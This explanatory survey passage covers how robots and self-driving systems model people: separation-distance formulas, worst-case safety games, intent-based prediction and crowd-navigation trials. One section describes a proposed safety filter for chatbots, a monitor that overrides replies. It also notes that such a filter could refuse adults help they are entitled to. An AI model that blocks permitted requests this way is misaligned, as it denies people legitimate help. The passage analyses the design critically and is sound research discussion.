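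Suppose a robot arm is swinging towards a worker at speed v_r when she starts walking towards it at speed v_h. During a reaction time, T_r, the arm carries on as before. It then brakes with deceleration a, which takes a time T_s = v_r / a and carries it a further v_r² / 2a. The worker keeps walking the whole time. The protective separation distance, S, adds up the ground that both of them cover, plus an allowance, C, for position errors and for how far a hand can reach into the monitored area before the sensor registers it:

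S = v_h · (T_r + T_s) + v_r · T_r + v_r² / 2a + C

If the system doesn't measure the worker's speed, v_h is 1.6 metres per second, as the survey *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) notes. The other values depend on the machine. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, use a reaction time of 0.15 seconds, a deceleration of 2.5 metres per second squared and an allowance of 0.25 metres for an industrial arm. If that arm is moving at 1 metre per second, the sum looks like this:

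| Part of the distance | Calculation | Metres |
|---|---|---|
| Worker walks while the arm reacts and brakes | 1.6 × (0.15 + 0.4) | 0.88 |
| Arm moves before it starts braking | 1 × 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Arm moves while braking | 1² / (2 × 2.5) | 0.20 |
| Allowance | | 0.25 |
| Protective separation distance | | 1.48 |

Walking by the worker accounts for more than half of the 1.48 metres. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) calculates 1.17 metres for another robot, including 0.85 for walking. The formula can also be solved for the fastest speed the arm may have at a given gap. With these settings, the arm may move at 0.56 metres per second when the worker is a metre away, and it must stand still once she is within 0.49 metres. Some factories use a simpler version. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes robot cells in which a laser scanner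 monitors two fields around the arm. The arm stops when someone enters the inner field. In the outer field, its permitted speed increases linearly with the person's distance from the arm.

The formula does not include what the worker wants. She could be looking at her phone or confused about which machine is running, and the distance would still protect her. Engineers can check each of the machine's numbers with a stopwatch and a tape measure. ISO 13855, a related standard on where to mount safety sensors, requires anyone measuring the response time to use the slowest of ten measurements, according to the trade publication Motion and Mechatronics. It is hard to imagine an equivalent test for a model of someone's intentions.

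The guarantee still depends on the person never moving faster than an assumed maximum speed. *Perceived safety in human–cobot interaction for fixed-path and real-time motion planning algorithms* states this condition openly, and its experiments used a maximum of 2 metres per second. ISO 13855 uses 1.6 metres per second for a walking body and 2 for a reaching hand, and someone running is faster than either. Designers sometimes assume a lower speed. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) uses 0.8 metres per second because the workspace is small, which gives a distance of about 0.35 metres. At 1.6 metres per second, the same arm would need about 0.53 metres.

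The robot's side of the formula can also be uncertain. A humanoid robot's stopping time depends on how it balances and where it is in its stride, according to *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026), and the robot may be walking towards the boundary meant to keep people away from it. The paper therefore presents its distance as a bound based on the longest measured stopping time, not as a certified value.

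### What the distance costs

The standard rule can leave a robot doing very little work around busy people. Parma and colleagues simulated 15,000 seconds (just over four hours) of an arm picking up and placing objects near a person whose movements they had recorded. Under the standard rule, the arm ran at 15 per cent of its normal pace on average and completed 41 laps. Another controller used the person's measured acceleration to predict the smallest gap between the person and the arm during an emergency stop. With this controller, the arm completed 789 laps and reached 93 per cent of its waypoints.

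The better model of the person accounts for only part of this gain, because the second controller could also swerve slightly, while the first had to stay exactly on its path. The second was also somewhat less safe. On the real arm, the person was sometimes inside the minimum distance while the arm was still moving towards her, because she had closed in faster than it could reverse. Parma and colleagues nevertheless conclude that their framework mathematically guarantees safety. They suggest increasing C to deal with such moments, which would presumably lose some of the 789 laps.

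Engineers can also shorten the distance by making the robot react and stop faster, which requires no prediction. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* gives the example of a robot that reacts in 4 milliseconds and stops within a tenth of a second. At 5 metres per second it needs 0.24 metres, not counting any allowance for locating the person. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) describes methods that let a robot keep working about 0.2 metres from a person, as long as sensors continuously track the person's pose. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* uses maps of where operators stand to propose a better layout for the fields.

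### A game against a virtual adversary

The separation rule suits an arm that can only slow down or stop. A robot that can also steer, or that takes time to turn, needs a more general method, so control engineers treat safety as a game. For example, suppose the delivery robot is moving at 1 metre per second towards a nurse and can brake at 2.5 metres per second squared. To simplify the arithmetic, suppose also that it reacts instantly and cannot reverse or steer.

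The designers first specify a failure set, which contains every state that counts as harm. Here, those are the states in which a moving robot hits the nurse. If she bumps into it after it has stopped, that doesn't count. They then define a safety margin, ℓ, which is negative inside the failure set and otherwise measures how far away failure is. In this case, ℓ can be the gap in metres between the robot and the nurse while the robot is moving.

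The margin describes only the present moment. The value function, V, describes the worst that could still happen:

V(s) = max over robot policies of [ min over the person's policies of ( min over time of ℓ ) ]

It is easiest to read from the inside out. The innermost part is the smallest margin that ever occurs under a given pair of policies. The person chooses the behaviour within the action bound that minimises this margin, and the robot chooses the policy that makes that worst case as good as possible. The nurse's worst behaviour is to walk straight at the robot at 1.6 metres per second, and the robot's best response is to brake at once. The robot travels 0.2 metres in the 0.4 seconds it takes to stop, and she covers 0.64 metres in that time, so V is the gap minus 0.84 metres.

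The states where V is at least zero form the safe set, from which the robot can always avoid failure. If the gap is 0.7 metres, the margin is still positive, but V is −0.14. No failure will occur if the nurse stands still, but the robot is no longer guaranteed to stop in time. Adding back the reaction time and the allowance raises the required gap from 0.84 metres to 1.48, so the industrial rule is a small game of this kind, already solved by hand.

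Most robots need a computer to solve the game, which it does by working backwards from the failure set with the equation

V(s) = max over a_R of [ min over a_H of ( min{ ℓ(s), V(s′) } ) ]

where s′ is the state that follows if the robot takes action a_R and the person takes action a_H. This takes too long to repeat every time the robot sees a new obstacle. Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, trains neural networks in advance to estimate the answer, for robot models with up to 13 state variables. Because V can never exceed ℓ, most of these networks learn only the correction to subtract from the measured distance (0.84 metres in the corridor). A network that gets the correction wrong will therefore never classify a point inside a detected obstacle as safe, although it could still let the robot approach too fast to stop.

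If the robot always played this game, it would be safe but would deliver few medicines. A safety filter lets an ordinary planner drive and steps in only when necessary. At each check, it starts from the current gap and calculates the worst the nurse could do next. Suppose the gap is 1.2 metres and the planner's next command is to continue at full speed for another tenth of a second. In the worst case, the gap shrinks by 0.26 metres to 0.94, which leaves V at 0.10, so the filter allows it. If the nurse does walk towards the robot, then at the next check another tenth of a second at full speed could bring the gap down to 0.68 metres, where V is negative, so the filter brakes. If she has stopped, the gap is 1.1 metres and the command only just passes.

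Bajcsy and Fisac (2024), in *Human-AI Safety*, call the person in this game a virtual adversary, a worst-case model of the nurse that does not estimate how likely any behaviour is. The mathematics gives this adversary a goal opposite to the robot's, as in chess, but only to find the worst case. The designers do not attribute that goal to anyone in the corridor. The safety guarantee holds whether the nurse is rushing to a patient or slips, provided her actions stay within the action bound.

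### Using goals to rule actions out

A wide action bound covers more behaviour but, as in the hospital corridor, can leave the robot no room to move. Bajcsy (2022), in *Bridging Safety and Learning in Human-Robot Interaction*, gives the example of a robot that has to leave the room to avoid everywhere a person could reach. Such a robot may find no path when there are many people around it, which is known as the freezing robot problem.

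Bajcsy's robust version of intent-driven prediction keeps worst-case reasoning but uses a model of the person's goals to shorten the list of actions. The robot calculates the probability of each action from its current belief about where the person is going, deletes any action whose probability falls below a threshold, and treats the rest as equally serious threats.

Suppose the nurse is probably heading for the supply room. Turning towards it is worth 0 to her, walking straight on is worth −1 and turning back is worth −5. With β = 1, the noisily rational formula gives these actions probabilities of 73, 27 and 0.5 per cent. If the threshold is 1 per cent, the robot ignores the possibility that she will turn back and guards fully against the other two actions, even though one is nearly three times as likely as the other. With β = 0.5, the probability of turning back rises to about 5 per cent,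 so the robot guards against that too.

This use of a goal model tolerates more error than an ordinary forecast does. The model can misjudge how likely each action is, as long as it doesn't rule out what the person actually does. Bajcsy tested this in simulations where people walked to one of seven goals missing from the robot's model, or around one of seven obstacles the robot didn't know about. When the goal model was wrong, an ordinary goal-based predictor could lead the robot to plan unsafe movements with confidence, while the shortened worst-case list led to safer plans. *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion* also reports more robust predictions when the robot's initial belief or its model of behaviour is wrong.

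However, the guarantee now depends partly on inferring the nurse's intentions correctly. If she remembers that she left her keys behind and turns round, the robot is no longer guarding against that movement.

### Widening the forecast when the person stops fitting it

Fisac and colleagues address the same problem with their quadcopter's running estimate of β, which widens the forecast when a person stops fitting the goal model. Bajcsy, who worked on that project, reports the tests more fully. In one of them, a pedestrian walks around a spill that isn't in the robot's model. A robot with a fixed low β makes large detours, and one with a fixed high β stays on course and comes dangerously close to her. With a running estimate, the robot makes a slight detour. The quadcopter had a collision after a bad forecast when its β was fixed at 20, but it avoided a pedestrian who turned unexpectedly when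 it estimated β as it flew.

This is still weaker than planning for the worst, because the planner ignores any place the person has less than a 1 per cent chance of reaching. Suppose confidence falls to zero and the forecast gives her an equal chance of stepping in any of four directions. Her chance of taking four steps straight ahead is then 1 in 256, or 0.4 per cent. The planner can therefore fail to allow for someone walking straight towards a destination missing from the robot's model, whereas a worst-case planner would allow for her.

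The robot also takes time to lose confidence. Using the map of a bookstore, Bajcsy calculates the shortest time in which the robot could learn that a person is heading for a goal it has not modelled. This time ranges from 0.9 to 2.72 seconds, depending on where the person starts. Someone walking at 1.6 metres per second would cover between 1.4 and 4.4 metres in that time.

Another of Bajcsy's systems controls a robot car merging into a roundabout next to a human driver. While the driver seems to be making room, the car guards against only some of the actions she could take. When her behaviour no longer fits the car's model of a driver making room, the car goes back to treating her as a hazard and guards against the full set. In simulation, a car that always guarded against the full set made an unnecessary emergency manoeuvre and gave up on merging. A car that used the smaller set without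 checking whether the model still fitted collided with the other driver.

In more recent work, the robot estimates whether a particular person will help to avoid a collision. Amiri and Hosseinzadeh (2025), in *Safe and Efficient Robot Action Planning in the Presence of Unconcerned Humans*, use a hidden variable that is 1 if the person takes the danger into account and 0 if she hasn't noticed the robot, doesn't recognise the danger or leaves safety to the robot. The robot updates its belief about this variable from how she moves. As a hedge, it also gives half the weight in its forecast to completely random actions.

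In a test where a wheeled robot and a person moved towards each other, the robot correctly identified both kinds of behaviour. Its measured deviation from the shortest path was 62 per cent higher when the person was unconcerned, which seems reasonable for protecting her. But the planner allows up to a 5 per cent chance of collision, because requiring zero would make it very conservative. It also models only a small set of human actions. The person can move at no more than 1 metre per second, along the length or width of the room, so the model rules out someone walking straight ahead at 1.6 metres per second, the speed used in the industrial standard.

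A robot can also try to make a person pay attention. In *Toward Safe and Efficient Human–Robot Interaction via Behavior-Driven Danger Signaling*, Hosseinzadeh, Sinopoli and Bobick present a system, tested in simulation, that turns on a self-driving car's warning signal when the risk of hitting a pedestrian starts to restrict the car's plan. The signal may alert the pedestrian, and the car uses her reaction to determine whether she is now paying attention.

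### From corridors to conversations

Bajcsy and Fisac propose applying the safety game to chatbots and other AI systems whose actions are words. Developers mostly make these systems safer by training them to give answers people prefer. Bajcsy and Fisac argue that this training leaves out something control engineers take for granted, that an answer harmless in itself can still lead to a situation where harm is hard to avoid.

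In one example, a child asks a chatbot for help preparing food, and the chatbot replies that the first step is to take a bowl. Nothing is wrong with that reply itself, but the child may microwave a metal bowl a few minutes later. A safety filter would anticipate this and change the reply to specify a microwave-safe bowl.

The proposal separates what people value from what they need. Values go into the objective, so the system can trade one against another. Needs become constraints that it must satisfy at all times, because violating them could do unacceptable and often irreparable damage. The parts of the game carry over as follows:

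| Part of the game | Delivery robot | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| State | Positions and speeds | The system's internal encoding of the conversation |
| Robot's or AI's action | Steer, brake | The next word or sentence |
| Failure set | Hitting someone while moving | Injury, financial ruin, psychological harm |
| Action bound | Speeds a person might reach | Replies and actions the user might choose |

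The filter has three parts. A fallback policy ignores the task and acts only to avoid failure. A monitor predicts whether the fallback would still succeed after the chatbot's proposed sentence. An intervention rule lets the sentence through if the monitor predicts success and otherwise replaces the sentence.

The central theorem is that if the monitor classifies the starting state as safe under the fallback, and the person stays within the action bound, the filtered system never enters the failure set as the AI represents it. The filter allows a sentence only if the fallback would still work afterwards. If no such sentence is available, it uses the fallback, which the previous check found to work. Every step therefore ends in a state where the fallback works, and the next check starts from that state. The result holds for any main model, including a badly trained one.

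The theorem also holds for any fallback, but a weak one makes the filter intervene more often. This is a bigger problem for a chatbot than for a robot, because a robot can usually brake. A chatbot's closest equivalent is to stop talking, which doesn't help a child who has already put a metal bowl in the microwave. Bajcsy and Fisac suggest using machine learning to train a better fallback against a simulated adversary. When they wrote, engineers had built safety filters only for physical systems.

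The version they call perfect also has a technical gap. Its equation for V averages over what the AI might observe next. That average can be positive even when some observations lead to failure, so a filter built from this equation would need to consider the worst observation as well as the worst human action.

### What the theorem leaves to its users

Someone has to decide what belongs in the failure set, and the decision matters a lot because the system never trades a constraint off against anything else. Bajcsy and Fisac want a range of people to be able to state their needs, and they list four ways to gather them. Designers can write general rules, or extract common-sense dangers from what a model has already learned. Individual users can state their own needs, such as avoiding a food they are allergic to, and the system can infer needs from a person's behaviour, such as avoiding a topic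 that distresses them.

These methods get needs into the system but do not settle disagreements about what counts as a need. "Psychological harm" could mean only lasting trauma, or it could include being upset for an afternoon. Under the broader meaning, almost any honest conversation could end in failure in the worst case, so the filter could approve very little. Bajcsy and Fisac expect standards and regulators to play a part, but they think researchers must first establish which assurances are possible.

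As evidence for the common-sense route, they showed GPT-4 a picture of a metal bowl in a microwave, and it recognised the danger. It also found several risks in a conversation about making popcorn, including that the bowl might not be microwave-safe. They call this evidence anecdotal, and the popcorn question was leading because it asked whether the user could possibly have come to harm. The examples also do not test whether a filter would leave harmless conversations alone, which it needs to do.

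The theorem's guarantee applies to the failure set as the AI represents it, which may differ from what happens to the person. A robot can measure a gap with a laser, but a chatbot may be unable to detect that the bowl is metal or, in an example from the paper, that something it wrote was a racist slight that hurt the reader. Bajcsy and Fisac propose making the AI's failure set cautious, so that it includes every state in which the person may have come to harm. This works if the system can detect when it lacks information. In their design, however, the filter reads the same internal encoding as the model it supervises, so it will also miss any hazard that the encoding leaves out. They concede that learned models will probably support only statistical assurances for the foreseeable future, and that a very unlikely disaster could still occur. They expect the assurances to improve as the models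 do.

The action bound is harder to set for a conversation than for a corridor. If it contains everything the child could physically do, telling the child to use a microwave-safe bowl doesn't help, because the child could ignore the advice. V would be negative whatever the chatbot said, and the theorem would not apply because the starting state would already be unsafe. The microwave example works only if the bound assumes that a child who hears a clear instruction will follow it. This assumption plays the same role as the approach speed of 1.6 metres per second in a factory, but no one has a table of comparable values for conversations. Bajcsy and Fisac call for "appropriate pessimism" and say that how to achieve it is an open question.

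The bound also determines how paternalistic the filter is. An adult may want to know how to fast for three days or put her savings into one company, and a filter that plans for the worst thing she might do with the answer would refuse to help her. Bajcsy and Fisac let designers exclude reckless behaviour from the bound, such as harmful actions a person takes knowing the consequences. The filter would then focus on harm that people do not foresee. In the microwave case, it would supply the missing fact and leave the decision to the user. The filter also restricts only the machine's output, so the user remains free to act as she likes.

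This answer is reasonable for the investor, but it fails for someone in a crisis. Bajcsy and Fisac cite a case in which a chatbot's replies fuelled a person's thoughts of self-harm. Such a person may understand the consequences, and a bound that excludes knowing self-harm would then leave them unprotected. Keeping those actions in the bound for everyone would make the chatbot treat every adult as a danger to themselves. To treat the two people differently, the system has to judge each one's state of mind, which the hazard model was meant to avoid.

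## Robots in crowds: why avoiding everyone can leave no path

The freezing robot problem can arise even when a robot does not plan for the worst. Many planners forecast where each person will probably go and avoid those places, which leaves no route in a dense enough crowd. Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, argues that better forecasts help only up to a point, because most don't account for people making room for one another.

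### How two forecasts fill a corridor

Suppose two nurses walk side by side down the middle of the 2.5-metre-wide corridor towards the delivery robot. Each is half a metre wide and they are 0.3 metres apart, so together they take up 1.3 metres and leave 0.6 metres on either side. The robot is half a metre wide and its planner requires 0.2 metres of clearance on each side, so it needs a gap of 0.9 metres.

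The robot forecasts each nurse separately with a constant-velocity model. Its estimate of her sideways speed has a standard deviation of about 0.2 metres per second, and it avoids anywhere within two standard deviations of her predicted position. The region it avoids grows by 0.4 metres on each side for every second of the forecast. The two nurses' regions merge less than 0.4 seconds into the forecast. At 1.5 seconds, the merged region is 2.5 metres wide and touches both walls.

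Watching the nurses doesn't fix this, because each new sensor reading only reduces the uncertainty about where they are now. The forecast spreads out again from there, so the corridor still appears blocked 1.5 seconds ahead. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2018) add in *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* that a robot in this position may swing back and forth between two directions instead of stopping.

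Some engineers tried to narrow the forecasts by building more detailed models of how individuals walk. Others kept the uncertainty at a small constant value, reasoning that the robot will see each person again before it reaches them. Trautman accepts that this works in a sparse crowd.

### Perfect forecasts can still leave no gap

Trautman and Andreas Krause first argued in 2010 that removing uncertainty would not solve the problem. Suppose the robot knows, to the centimetre, the straight paths both nurses will take. The gaps at the sides are still 0.6 metres wide and the robot needs 0.9, so it has no path. But people usually make room. If the nurses saw the robot coming and moved 0.3 metres towards one wall, the gap on the other side would be exactly wide enough.

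The general argument uses a cost, c, that adds up the length of the robot's path and penalties for collisions. If the planner knows the paths z₁ to zₙ that n people will take, it looks for the robot path f_R with the lowest value of

c(f_R, z₁, …, zₙ)

The planner treats those n paths as fixed, so it doesn't expect anyone to make room for the robot. In a room of fixed size, each extra person leaves less free space, and the best available path gets worse as the crowd grows. Uncertainty about where people will go adds to the space the robot has to avoid, so this kind of planner does best with perfect forecasts. Narrower forecasts let the robot keep moving in denser crowds, but it will still freeze if the crowd is dense enough.

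A "perfect" forecast here gives the path each person will take whatever the robot does, so the planner doesn't account for how people's actions depend on the robot's plan. If the forecast correctly predicted how the nurses would respond to each path the robot might choose, it would reveal the gap. The robot could be certain that both nurses are heading for the ward behind it and still find no way through, because knowing their goals doesn't tell it how they would respond to its movements.

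### Forecasting everyone's path together

Trautman's remedy treats the robot as one more member of the crowd. In place of separate forecasts, the planner uses a single probability distribution over the robot's path and everyone else's,

p(f_R, f₁, …, fₙ | z)

where z is everything the robot has observed so far. He calls the method interacting Gaussian processes. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over whole curves, and recordings of people walking show how straight and smooth those curves should be.

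The planner begins with a separate forecast for each person and one for the robot. A destination enters as if it were a measurement of where the path ends. The planner then multiplies these forecasts by an interaction term for every pair, at every moment:

1 − α · exp(−d² / 2h²)

Here d is the distance between the two, h is about the closest that pedestrians normally pass each other, and α is between 0.9 and 0.99. With α = 0.99, the term is 0.01 if they are in the same place, 0.40 at distance h and 0.87 at 2h. Combinations of paths that bring two people very close together therefore become improbable.

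No exact formula exists for the result, so the computer draws many random combinations of paths, one path for each person and one for the robot, and weights each combination by its interaction terms. The robot takes the first step of its path in the most probable combination. It repeats the calculation with new observations about ten times a second. To keep up that rate in the tests described below, it considered only the five people it was most likely to hit.

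A simplified case with one nurse shows why this produces cooperation. She and the robot approach head-on and need to be 0.8 metres apart sideways when they pass, but both would rather go straight. A sideways shift of x metres multiplies the probability of a path by exp(−x²/0.32), a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.4 metres. The parameter h is also 0.4 metres.

| Who moves aside | Weight of the two paths | Interaction term | Product |
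|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Nurse, by 0.8 m | 0.14 | 0.87 | 0.12 |
| Robot, by 0.8 m | 0.14 | 0.87 | 0.12 |
| Both, by 0.4 m each | 0.37 | 0.87 | 0.32 |

The robot moves 0.4 metres aside and predicts that she will do the same. If she keeps coming straight at it, the new observations narrow its forecast of her path. Once the forecast's standard deviation is down to 0.1 metres, the option in which both move has a product below 0.001, while the option in which only the robot moves stays at 0.12, so the robot gives way completely.

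This planner picks the most probable outcome, which may not be the least harmful. A collision is improbable in the model but never ruled out, so the method lacks the guarantee that a worst-case planner provides.

In a first test, Trautman used video filmed from above a doorway at ETH Zurich, in which people walk through groups coming the other way. He gave the planner the same start and destination as one of the pedestrians. Over ten runs, it took much the same route as that person, while a planner that expected no cooperation usually went far around the crowd. However, the people in the video were making room for another person, so a live test was needed to find out whether they would do the same for a robot.

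### Lunchtime at Caltech

Trautman ran that test over about three months in a student dining hall at Caltech. A wheeled robot in a sun hat, with a tablet for a face, had to cross six metres of floor between the pizza, the buffet and the soda fountain. It moved at no more than 0.3 metres per second. Cameras in the ceiling tracked the diners. Signs warned them about the robot, but nobody told them how to behave. At the busiest times there was about one person per square metre, roughly shoulder to shoulder.

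In 85 of the 488 runs, one of six people drove the robot by remote control, and in 80 a simple reactive planner steered it. In the rest, Trautman compared three planners that forecast people's paths. He counted a run as unsafe if he had to stop the robot because a collision with a person or a wall looked imminent.

| Planner | Considers several destinations per person | Expects people to make room | Unsafe runs |
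|---|---|---|---|
| Noncooperative | Yes | No | 80 of 126 (63%) |
| Interacting, simpler forecasts | No | Yes | 25 of 89 (28%) |
| Interacting, full version | Yes | Yes | 21 of 108 (19%) |

The noncooperative planner was unsafe more than three times as often as the full version. It was also unsafe more than twice as often as the simpler interacting planner, even though it had a better model of where people were going. In this crowd, modeling how people respond to the robot mattered more than modeling their goals in detail.

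The robot that avoided everyone was the dangerous one because, with no path through the middle, it tended to creep along the edge of the room and could not steer precisely enough to keep off the walls. The reactive planner could only drive straight ahead and choose a speed, so in a thick crowd it barely moved until people left. It completed no run in which the average density was above 0.55 people per square metre.

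Trautman, Ma and colleagues (2013) conclude in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* that the full version of the planner performs comparably with human drivers at densities near 1 person per square metre. Its times to cross the room were comparable, but it was less safe. All five of its runs in the two densest bands were unsafe, while the human drivers never needed an emergency stop. The timing comparison pools the sparse data from 0.6 to 1 person per square metre and leaves out runs that ended early.

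Trautman himself followed the robot on every run and decided when to stop it, which could have affected both the crowd's behaviour and the count. This seems unlikely to explain a difference as large as 63 per cent against 19.

### Expecting everyone to give way

A planner can also make the opposite mistake and assume that people will clear whatever path it chooses. In the example with one nurse, it would pick the second row of the table, in which she moves 0.8 metres and the robot doesn't move at all. Trautman objects that such a planner treats the crowd as something it can control, which would make the robot obnoxious and possibly dangerous. If the nurse is reading a chart, neither of them avoids the collision. (A self-driving car that counts on other drivers to brake runs the same risk.)

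Simulated crowds can hide this mistake. Trautman and Patel write in *Real Time Crowd Navigation From First Principles of Probability Theory* that people in common simulators yield so readily that the best policy is to drive blindly in a straight line. SARL, a planner trained by reinforcement learning, had no collisions in its developers' simulations. When Trautman and Patel tested it on recordings of a congested crowd, it came within 0.21 metres of someone in 17 per cent of runs, closer than any two people in the recordings came to each other.

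Reciprocal collision avoidance lies between the two extremes. Each agent calculates the smallest change in their relative velocity that would prevent a collision, and makes half of that change. Suppose the robot and the nurse will meet in two seconds and need to be 0.8 metres apart sideways. They must separate at 0.4 metres per second, so the robot moves sideways at 0.2 metres per second and leaves the other 0.2 to the nurse.

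This works very well when all the robots follow the rule. They don't collide, and they don't repeatedly step the same way while trying to pass each other. But if the nurse walks straight on, the robot's first correction provides only half the separation they need, and the robot has less time left to correct again. Malmir, Rahmati and colleagues (2027) note in *TASC* that real pedestrians do not reliably take their half of the responsibility, and that ORCA, the standard version of the method, then fails.

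Trautman tried an earlier version in the dining hall and found it unsafe even with one pedestrian. Sometimes the robot didn't react to a person walking directly at it. He blames both noisy tracking and the assumption about how people choose their velocities, so his test doesn't show how much of the failure came from people not reciprocating.

*HiCrowd* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner comparison by testing five planners in simulation, on 500 episodes built from recordings of real pedestrians. In one condition, simulated pedestrians had the same starts and destinations as the recorded ones but used ORCA to avoid the robot. In the other, they replayed the recorded paths and ignored the robot.

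| Planner | Collisions if people react | Collisions if they don't | Ran out of time if they don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiCrowd | 0% | 12% | 0% |
| HiCrowd without crowd-following | 0% | 9% | 15% |
| ORCA | 0% | 26% | 13% |
| CrowdAttn (learned) | 0% | 44% | 1% |
| SARL (learned) | 0% | 71% | 5% |

All five would have looked equally safe in a test with only reacting pedestrians. ORCA had the most favourable conditions possible there, because every pedestrian also followed ORCA's rule, yet it ran out of time in 23 per cent of those episodes. Replayed pedestrians are harder to avoid than real ones, since most people will at least try not to walk into a robot. A real crowd would probably fall between the two conditions.

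### Following people instead of avoiding them

HiCrowd, the planner in the top row, uses people as guides. It groups nearby people who are close together and moving alike. Training rewarded it for reaching its destination and for staying near the most suitable group while matching that group's speed and direction. The trained policy picks a point for the robot to follow, and a second, short-range planner steers the robot towards that point while keeping clear of people.

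The short-range planner still treats each person as an object moving at constant velocity. Used alone, it had slightly fewer collisions than the full system when nobody reacted, but it averaged 41 seconds instead of 22, and the robot stood still in 5.6 per cent of time steps instead of 0.1. Following a group helps because the people in front have already found or made a gap. The robot doesn't need to predict where they are going or whether they would yield to it.

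This approach depends on someone going the robot's way. Zhu and colleagues say the benefit is largest in dense crowds with structured flows. A robot might have had little to follow in the Caltech dining hall, where people crossed in every direction and rarely formed steady streams.

### A few more results from simulation

Malmir and colleagues show how a robot can avoid freezing at the expense of safety. They trained a planner in a simulated room, ten metres square, where people walked around the robot only if it was in front of them and within two metres. The training penalised running out of time as heavily as hitting someone. The robot ran out of time in fewer than 0.5 per cent of 30,000 episodes, but it collided with someone in 4.5 per cent of episodes with five pedestrians and 17.4 per cent with ten, a density of only 0.1 people per square metre.

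Adding a rule to stop when a collision might be less than two seconds away raised the collision rate to 30.9 per cent with ten pedestrians, because the simulated people walked into the stationary robot. Malmir and colleagues think that stopping would be the safer way to fail among real people, and they do not recommend their robot's low rate of freezing as a target.

Recognising that an obstacle is a person can change a robot's behaviour even without a model of what the person wants. In *Prediction-Error-Tightened MPC for Socially Compliant Crowd Navigation*, Febbraro, Rollo and colleagues (2026) ran one controller in two modes, with 60 simulated crowd scenarios for each. The first mode gave each pedestrian a personal space that was longer in front and grew with the relative speed of robot and pedestrian, while the second treated pedestrians as ordinary obstacles. The robot overlapped someone's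 personal space for 2.11 per cent of the observed time in the first mode and 22.84 per cent in the second. With 16 pedestrians, the figures were 3.04 and 33.56 per cent.

The direction of this result is unsurprising, since the first mode was designed to avoid the same zones that the study measured. Overlapping a zone also doesn't mean touching a person. The study supports the modest claim that a robot can intrude on people much less while still modelling them as hazards, if the hazard has the right shape. That shape causes problems in narrow places. At any relative speed above 0.5 metres per second, the personal space is 3 metres wide, which is wider than the hospital corridor. Febbraro and colleagues let the controller shrink the required distance at a penalty, because otherwise a robot in that corridor would freeze.

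Such results are hard to compare. *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* (2026) points out that many demonstrations in dense crowds don't report controlled densities or tests at densities different from those the developers used. A robot that copes with ten people in a large hall may not cope with ten in a lift lobby.

### Real people in 2026

Zhu and colleagues also tested HiCrowd, without retraining, in a science museum in Japan on a busy holiday. In 20 trials, often with around ten people to get past, they saw no collisions or freezing, including when the robot moved against or across the flow. They also used it at Expo 2025 in Osaka. For safety, the robot moved by itself only while a supervisor held its handle, so visitors may have made room for the supervisor. They ran no other planner in the museum, so the trials show that HiCrowd can work there but not that it works better than other planners.

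The most careful recent test with real people casts doubt on how far they cooperate. Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance*, put two people and a robot into a workspace 3.5 metres square. The people built towers of blocks at tables around the edge, which made them cross the room repeatedly, and the robot drove from table to table at up to 0.3 metres per second. The study used data from 80 people, half in Michigan and half in Toulouse. Each pair worked alongside the same controller five times, with a different way of predicting people each time:

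- no awareness of people at all
- people stay where they are
- people keep their current velocity
- a neural network trained on recorded pedestrians
- CoHAN, which plans the robot's and people's paths together and assumes that both sides cooperate

Researchers usually score predictions of people's movement by the average distance between a person's predicted and actual positions. A lower error went with slightly lower productivity for the people and for the team as a whole, and with no clear change in how much work or discomfort people reported. One reason lower error did not help is that predictions with the same average error can be wrong in very different ways. If the robot underestimates someone's speed, it may start to cross in front of her without enough time and block her path.

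Teams got more done with the robot that ignored people than with either of the two models that allow for cooperation, presumably because people walked around that robot. Some participants also found it more predictable. Trautman and Patel's blind, straight-line policy thus did well among real people, but the robot was slow, the participants knew it was there, and the study did not count collisions. People also reported more discomfort with this robot than with the one that used the neural network.

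Stratton and colleagues then measured how much the robot and the people each did to avoid collisions. A positive score means moving to prevent a collision, and a negative score means moving further into the path of one. In Toulouse, the robot averaged 0.183 and the people 0.024. In Michigan, the robot averaged 0.032 and the people −0.041, so on average the people there did not cooperate. They often ignored the robot and reached around it for their blocks, and it sometimes got stuck beside a table.

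This does not overturn the cafeteria result, because the diners were crossing an open floor. Trautman's planner also gave way when someone didn't cooperate, whereas CoHAN relies on the robot and the person doing equal shares of the avoiding. Both studies suggest that predicting each person's path more accurately is not enough, but they differ on how much people will help a robot. The robot's size may explain the difference, since the one in Toulouse weighed 227 kilograms and the one in Michigan about 25, but the two groups of people also differed in age and culture. A planner that assumed people would move over by a fixed distance would have been wrong in at least one of the two places, and would do better to estimate the distance for each person as she approaches.

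## Self-driving cars: obstacles, negotiating drivers and traffic officers

Designers of self-driving cars face the same modelling choices as designers of robots that move through crowds, but at speeds where a wrong choice can kill someone. All three questions from the opening section arise on the road. A pedestrian whose path a test car predicted wrongly raises the question of whether a person's action depends on a goal. Drivers who react to the car beside them raise the question of whether a person's action depends on the machine's plan. Police officers and firefighters, whose instructions a car has to follow, raise the question of whether what a person wants should shape the machine's objective.

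### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo SUV with a human operator behind the wheel and an experimental driving system built by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the crash from the system's records.

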